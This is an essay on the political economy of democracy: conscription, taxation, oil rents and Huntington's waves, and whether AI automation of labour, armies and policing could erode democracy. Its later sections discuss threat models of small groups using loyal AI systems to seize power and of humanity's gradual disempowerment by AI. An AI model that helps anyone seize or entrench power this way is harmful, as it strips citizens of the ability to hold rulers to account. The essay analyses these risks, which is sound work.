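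This pattern suggests that rulers extended the vote in return for military service more than out of fear. If they had mainly feared armed men coming home, reforms should have clustered after the fighting stopped and included other changes, such as ending a monarch's control of the government. Ingesson and colleagues found no link between conscription and any wider move to democracy. They matched each reform to conditions in the year before, so a 1919 law could still count as a wartime one. The result is only suggestive, because there were just 47 extensions of the vote, and fewer still in wartime. An earlier comparison by Stephan Pfaffenzeller, which mostly did not follow countries over time, found no effect.

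Ingesson and colleagues also studied whether conscription helps democracies survive, and found that democracies with conscription were not less likely to suffer coups. Their data did not support the common belief that an army of ordinary citizens protects democracy because such soldiers would not help a small group of officers seize power. General George Marshall made this argument to the US Congress after the Second World War.

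Mass armies also existed for a shorter time than the history of democracy might suggest. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, measured the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Before railroads, an army had to carry its supplies or live off the land, so an army of millions would soon have starved. From 1859, when railroads first played a major part in a war, great powers at war had on average about 2 million more men under arms. The share of the population in the military rose by about 2 percentage points, enough to more than double the eighteenth-century average of 1.6 percent.

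The trend reversed around 1970, as cruise missiles and other precision weapons let states strike from a distance. The share of people mobilized in wartime fell back to roughly its pre-1859 level. Onorato and colleagues are more cautious about this decline, because the great powers have fought few wars since then. They also found that the share mobilized was about 1.3 percentage points higher when a great power was a democracy, as one would expect if political rights made people more willing to serve.

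Conscription and democracy have not always gone together. Prussia adopted universal conscription in 1813, Japan in 1873, Russia in 1874 and Communist China in 1953, though none of them was a democracy at the time. In Britain, a large proportion of men could already vote before conscription began in 1916.

### Taxes and oil

Rulers also need money, which Huntington considered in *The Third Wave*. Oil revenue goes directly to the state, so the government has less need to tax its citizens, and citizens who pay little tax have less reason to demand representation. Political scientists call a country that relies mainly on such income a rentier state.

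The political scientist Michael Ross tested the link between taxes and representation using data from 113 countries. Morrison reports that Ross found no support for Huntington's version, in which higher taxes by themselves create a demand for representation. Ross did find support for a narrower claim, that people demand representation when they get too few government services for the taxes they pay. A ruler may therefore be able to tax heavily and keep power if the services are good enough.

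Morrison's own study suggests that oil money protects democracies as well as dictatorships. It covers all government income other than taxes, including foreign aid and borrowing, between 1973 and 2001. Such income paid for an average of 27 percent of government spending. Both democracies and dictatorships were less likely to change when they had more of it. Dictatorships with more of this income also spent more on social programs, and democracies with more of it taxed their elites less.

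The earlier example shows why this could help a democracy. If oil provides half of the 30 units that the government shares out, the tax rate can fall to 15 percent. The elites then pay 7.5 units and still get back 3, so their loss drops from 24 percent to 9 percent and they have less reason to back a coup. But the example leaves out an incentive to seize the state, since whoever does so also gets the oil money.

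Another challenge to the "oil curse" is that many oil states may have been authoritarian before they found oil. To account for this, Haber and Menaldo (2010) compared the same countries before and after they became producers. The appendices to their paper, *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, describe how they traced the share of government revenue from oil, gas and minerals in 18 major exporters, going back to independence or 1800 where records allowed. They found no evidence that growing reliance on resources made countries more authoritarian over the long run.

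That is a better design than comparing Saudi Arabia with Sweden. But Haber and Menaldo included only countries whose democracy scores had changed at some point, and the 18 do not include Saudi Arabia, Qatar or the United Arab Emirates. If oil works mainly by preventing change, as Morrison's results suggest, leaving out the countries that never changed removes some of the best evidence of its effect. Norway, meanwhile, was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. The safest conclusion is that income from outside the tax system helps whoever already holds power.

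### Do these theories fit the waves?

The first wave best fits the idea that democracy depended on mass labor and mass armies, especially in the wave's last years. Many of the suffrage laws came around the First World War, when factories and armies both needed enormous numbers of people. But Huntington's first wave began in the 1820s, more than thirty years before railroads made mass armies possible. Doorenspleet's stricter definition moves the start to 1893, which fits better.

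The reverse waves are harder to explain this way, because both came while states still relied heavily on factory workers and conscripts. Italy and Japan had universal conscription when their democracies ended between the world wars. Germany had one of the world's largest industrial workforces, but its case is less clear for armies because it had no conscription between 1919 and 1934. During the second reverse wave, conscript armies carried out coups in Greece, Turkey and Argentina. That period is a weaker test of the labor theory, since several of the countries that lost democracy, such as Nigeria and Pakistan, had little industry.

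The third wave presents the opposite problem, because democracy spread to dozens of countries while rich countries were moving away from conscription and factory work. Britain had ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973, a year before the wave began. France and Spain ended it around 2001 and Germany in 2011. Manufacturing's share of jobs also shrank across the rich world, falling well below van Noort's 25 percent in Britain and the United States. None of these five countries became a dictatorship afterward. Recent backsliding does not follow conscription closely either. Turkey still conscripts young men, and its democracy has declined much further than Germany's.

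This record shows that needing workers and conscripts did not guarantee democracy, and that rich democracies did not collapse when they stopped conscripting soldiers. It does not show that workers and soldiers were unimportant. A depression or a foreign invasion can end a democracy even if its people have considerable leverage, and conscripts may have helped create democracies that later survived without them. Wave dates are also an imprecise test of their importance, because the waves combine countries that changed for different reasons and, as Randahl's simulations suggest, may owe much to chance.

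Rulers still depended on their citizens after conscription ended. Governments replaced conscripts with volunteers, and people who left the factories mostly found other work and went on paying taxes. A government that wanted to use force at home still needed soldiers and police officers willing to follow orders. The decline of conscription and factory work changed the kinds of leverage people had, but it does not show what happens when most of that leverage disappears.

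## Would AI remove these supports, and would democracy then fall?

Under large-scale automation, AI and robots would do most work more cheaply than people, including the work of soldiers and police. Ordinary people would lose most of the leverage they still have. Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, argues that democracy would then probably decline, based on the long run of history and the theory of why elites share power.

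States have existed for about five thousand years, and until the last two hundred nearly all of them were dictatorships. Trends that last a couple of centuries often reverse. Democracy in ancient Greece died out after a few hundred years, and the European witch hunts surged in the sixteenth century and had nearly ended by the early eighteenth. Garfinkel estimated a roughly 80% chance that, if people and states still exist in a thousand years, a much smaller share of people will live in democracies than do today.

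The weak point is Garfinkel's claim that such trends "often" reverse. He does not count how many reversed and how many lasted, and he notes that the spread of Christianity and Islam has not reversed after well over a thousand years. The societies in his five thousand years of history were also almost all farming societies. They are a good guide to the future only if it shares the conditions that made dictatorship normal in them, so his argument depends mostly on his second reason.

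Here he follows Acemoglu and Robinson. In farming societies wealth was mostly land, which the poor could divide among themselves, so landowners risked ruin under democracy. A car factory is harder to split up, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Industrial elites also gained from tax-funded schools, because they needed educated workers. These elites had less to fear from voters than landowners did, and strikes and urban crowds made it riskier for them to refuse people the vote.

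Automation would undo both changes. Strikes and draft resistance would lose their force, and machines could put down protests. Most people might live on welfare payments while owners lived on their investments. Voters would then want more redistribution, but elites would no longer get a productive workforce in return. Garfinkel describes the present as a valley between industrialization and automation, with conditions that happen to suit democracy.

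### Slow decline or sudden seizure

Later writers have added other routes to the same result. Von Knebel describes an economic path and a military one. On the economic path, rising inequality makes redistribution costlier for the rich, so they fight harder to block it and inequality rises further. On the military path, rulers stop needing large civilian armies, while autonomous weapons and surveillance make revolts easier to prevent. He considers the economic path the greater threat.

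Von Knebel also discusses information, which Garfinkel leaves out. Soviet planners could not process enough of it to run an economy well from the center, while democracies adapted better to changing circumstances. AI might let a dictatorship overcome that problem, and he thinks this advantage of democracies is the one most likely to disappear.

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, by the economist Carvalho (2025), focuses on the end of the "mutual dependency" between workers and owners of capital. Elites who no longer needed educated workers would have reason to undo reforms such as public education. Carvalho presents this as a possible catastrophe worth examining but does not claim it is the most likely outcome. *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine named after the "resource curse" of oil states, argues that AI would make governments more authoritarian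 if they followed their incentives.

Voters could lose power without anyone abolishing elections. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote a paper on the "gradual disempowerment" of humanity by AI, compared their position to that of the English aristocracy in an interview with Wiblin. Before the Industrial Revolution the aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. Kings kept their titles but became figureheads. Voters might likewise keep their formal rights while governments that no longer needed them stopped serving them. Today's rich have reason to worry too, since owning the land didn't secure the aristocrats most of the new wealth.

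A small group might also seize power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that advanced AI could make this possible with few human helpers. Davidson extends the warning to companies that could gain unprecedented political and military power in an interview with Gultasli, *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*. The soldiers and officials behind the coups Huntington described could have refused to take part or warned someone, but machines loyal to one person would do neither.

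Rulers have long tried to get around this problem. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* compares autonomous weapons to the old practice of recruiting police from a different ethnic group than the people they control, so that the police feel less sympathy for those people. This version of the argument requires much less automation than Garfinkel's, because a country's army and police could stop depending on people while people still did most of the country's jobs.

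Huntington's waves play almost no part in these arguments. Garfinkel mentions one period of major backsliding within a rising trend but does not name Huntington. Von Knebel relies on Bermeo for the idea of backsliding and on Boese and colleagues for how seldom democracies recover from it. Carvalho's bibliography does not include Huntington, and *How did we get to democracy?*, a history Sophia and Arslan wrote for an AI safety program, relies on V-Dem research. No prominent AI text appears to take its argument from *The Third Wave*. Doubts about the waves therefore barely weaken the AI argument. But the current backsliding is weak evidence for that argument, because it began before AI could replace many workers or soldiers.

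### What changes in the calculation

The earlier worked example helps to show which parts of the argument matter most. Elites were 10 percent of the people and received 50 of the country's 100 units of income. Suppose automation raises their income to 80 units while the total stays the same:

| Elites' income | Tax rate | Elites pay | Elites get back | Net loss | Share of their income lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
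| 50 | 30% | 15 | 3 | 12 | 24% |
| 80 | 30% | 24 | 3 | 21 | 26% |
| 80 | 60% | 48 | 6 | 42 | 52.5% |

At the old tax rate, democracy costs elites 26 percent of their income, hardly more than before. Even if they received all 100 units, they would lose only 27 percent. Their loss does rise from 12 units to 21, so they could justify spending more on repression. But the loss becomes severe only if voters also raise taxes. Voters probably would, since the other 90 percent of people would earn just 20 units between them.

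Cheaper repression makes an even bigger difference. In the original example, elites accepted losing 12 units to taxes because strikes would have cost them 15. If robots kept the factories running and a strike cost only 2 units, elites would gain from repression even at the old tax rate and with no rise in inequality. The argument therefore depends mainly on cheaper repression and higher tax demands, and cheap enough repression would be enough on its own.

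The model treats elites as one group with one interest, which makes repression look safer for them than it is. A ruler with an automated army would not need shareholders either and could take their property. Some rich people might prefer a 60 percent tax to that risk.

### Would democracy outlive its origins?

Democracy may no longer need the conditions that produced it. Once it has lasted for a while, officers get used to obeying elected governments, parties organize around elections, and the rich stop fighting over who may vote. Sophia and Arslan describe civil society, the rule of law and well-established parties as a "protective belt" that helps democracies last. All of these supports are distinct from a need for workers or conscripts.

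*Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, which builds on their post, replies that we should ask what gives these institutions their power. A union matters largely because its members can stop work. A court can restrain a president only if officials and police carry out its rulings. If machines replaced the workers and the police, the union and the court might still exist but have much less effect.

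Democracies have already survived the loss of several conditions that supposedly created them. This history can't settle whether they would survive advanced AI, but it puts some burden on those who think the next loss will end democracy to explain why it would be different. Their best answer is that earlier changes replaced one kind of government dependence on citizens with another, whereas large-scale automation could remove most kinds at once.

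Pensioners are a more everyday counterexample. Most of them neither work nor fight, yet parties compete for their votes and governments hesitate to cut their pensions. But they live among people who do have leverage. Their children work and pay taxes, and today's workers expect pensions of their own. A ruler who canceled elections to cut pensions would face opposition from these workers as well as from pensioners. Pensioners' influence is good evidence that a group can keep its rights without leverage of its own, but it is weaker evidence about a country where nearly everyone lacks leverage.

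Such a country might not treat its people badly. Von Knebel suggests that elites could provide basic services to secure their power, as rulers in the Gulf states do. He thinks such autocracies might be the most stable of all, because they would have popular support.

### Can elections keep up?

In *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, Boix (2021) is more hopeful about rich countries. Like Acemoglu and Robinson, he thinks people accept democracy when they would lose less under it than by imposing a dictatorship. Growth makes democracy easier to accept, because extra income matters less to people who are already rich.

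In the scenario Boix thought more likely, AI replaces all workers except the highly skilled. In his other scenario, it replaces all labor, and the owners of capital receive all the income from production. He expects political polarization in rich democracies, but also expects parties that want to win elections to respond to new hardships. Poorer countries are in more danger. Once cheap labor no longer matters, companies may move factories back to rich countries, closer to their customers, and poorer countries would lose the industry that might have supported democracy.

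Boix thinks AI and democracy can be reconciled if governments respond in time, and he ends by proposing policies to strengthen democratic institutions. His first scenario now looks less plausible because it relied on research that rated jobs involving new ideas as hard to automate, and AI has since advanced rapidly in programming and mathematics. Carvalho argues that displaced workers could once move up to jobs that required more thinking, but that AI may leave them no such jobs to move into.

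Growth could still make democracy much easier for elites to accept. If automation made the economy of the worked example ten times larger, elites with 80 percent of the income would keep 380 units after paying a 60 percent tax and receiving their share of the revenue, ten times what they kept under democracy before automation. They might still want more, or want power for its own sake, and if repression cost almost nothing, even a small gain could tempt them to use it.

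The record on income is also less reassuring than it looks, because wealth seems to protect democracies from starting to backslide but not from breaking down once they do. Von Knebel therefore recommends watching closely for early signs of decline over the next five to ten years. Boix's hope that parties will respond to hardship also depends on democracy still working. Parties respond because elections decide who governs, and the pessimists doubt that elections would continue to do so.

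### Could voters tax or own the machines?

Voters do not have to rely on the generosity of AI companies, because the law compels companies to pay taxes and their owners depend on courts and police to protect their property. Voters who acted early enough could also make the public a part owner of AI.

Public ownership would ease the conflict over taxes. If a public fund held AI capital that earned 30 of the country's 100 units, the government could make the same payments as in the original example without taxing anyone. Elites would then gain from a coup only by seizing the fund, which would be a real temptation, as oil is. But the evidence on oil suggests that such income helps whoever already holds power, including democratic governments, so a great deal would depend on whether the country was still a working democracy when the money arrived.

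AI could be hard to tax. Carvalho expects income tax revenue to fall sharply just as more people need welfare. To shift taxes onto companies and capital, governments might have to strike a deal with the AI industry, which could then demand a say in how they spend the money. Governments outside the United States could also find little profit to tax, because an American AI company could hold its intellectual property in a tax haven and charge its subsidiaries in their countries for using it.

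Boix argues that owners accept democracy more readily when they can move their assets out of a government's reach, but that this mobility also keeps voters from taxing the assets. Data centers are easier to tax than software because they cannot move, so their owners have more to fear from voters.

Cheap AI would help with some of this. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong, inexpensive model in January 2025, Carvalho considered a future in which small organizations and most countries could run their own advanced systems. The few leading AI companies would then have much less power over governments. But elites still would not need workers, and Carvalho thinks this would endanger democracy however competitive the AI industry was.

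### Weapons and orders

Cheap drones might give citizens back some of the power they lost as workers and conscripts. Von Knebel cites a forecast that fully autonomous weapons will become widely available outside governments within two decades, in which case rulers might again have reason to appease their people. A reader's reply to *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* indirectly supports this idea. The reader disputes that masses of interchangeable peasant soldiers ever helped democracy, and credits large classes of well-trained yeomen, the most effective fighters of their day. Skilled drone operators could perhaps play a similar part.

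The historical evidence that armed citizens protect democracy is poor, however. Libyans owned about 15 guns per 100 people in 2007, but the rebels of 2011 still needed NATO's air power to overthrow Muammar al-Qaddafi. A government would probably have better drones than its opponents, as well as defenses against theirs. Drones would also be just as available to militias and terrorists as to ordinary citizens. Huntington lists breakdowns of law and order among the causes of the reverse waves, so weapons that make revolt easier could end democracies as well as protect them.

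AI might also strengthen democracy directly. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) suggests that it could give citizens a larger role in making policy and even designing institutions. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, AI agents could help democracy, but people should not depend on them or assume that they will favor democratic values by default.

Military AI could even be a better safeguard than soldiers. Conscript armies have carried out many coups, whereas designers might build military AI that refuses illegal orders from anyone, including the president. This safeguard depends on solving a hard engineering problem and on who decides what counts as legal. It would be most useful against an open coup. It might do little against the kind of leader Bermeo describes, who takes over the courts one lawful step at a time, because the orders could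 be legal by the time that leader needed force.

### How much has changed by late 2026?

Measured changes in work so far are small compared with the scenario. Employees still receive roughly half of all US income in pay and benefits. Labor's share has shrunk, but much of the decline predates modern AI. Boix cites a different measure, by which the share fell from about 64 percent in the postwar decades to 58 percent from the mid-1980s onward.

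In Census Bureau surveys, only a minority of US businesses report using AI. A business that uses AI may still need its staff, and AI does not always weaken their bargaining position. Von Knebel (2025) accepts in *When We Are No Longer Needed* that earlier technologies sometimes strengthened workers' position by making them more productive. Employees still receive about half of national income, so a general strike would be extremely costly.

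Armed forces also still depend on people. The United States has about 1.3 million people on active duty. Its Replicator program aimed to field thousands of autonomous systems, but as *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* acknowledges, such systems still need supplies, maintenance and organization. Russia and Ukraine have used drones on an enormous scale in their war but have still had to mobilize hundreds of thousands of soldiers. Von Knebel expects governments to need fewer military personnel, but does not expect drones to replace them entirely in the near term.

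Surveillance is further along. By 2019, according to a Carnegie index cited in the same essay, at least 75 of 176 countries were using AI for surveillance, and 64 were using facial recognition. This is closer to Huntington's "electronic dictatorship" than to the loss of workers' leverage. But it lowers the cost of repression, the factor that matters most in the worked example, although governments still need police officers to arrest the people their cameras identify.

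The other claims are forecasts, including mass unemployment, armies that need few soldiers, and elites who turn against elections. Labor's share of income may also be a poor early warning sign, because a government could automate its police and army while most people still had jobs. A better sign would be how many people must cooperate before a government can use force against its own citizens.
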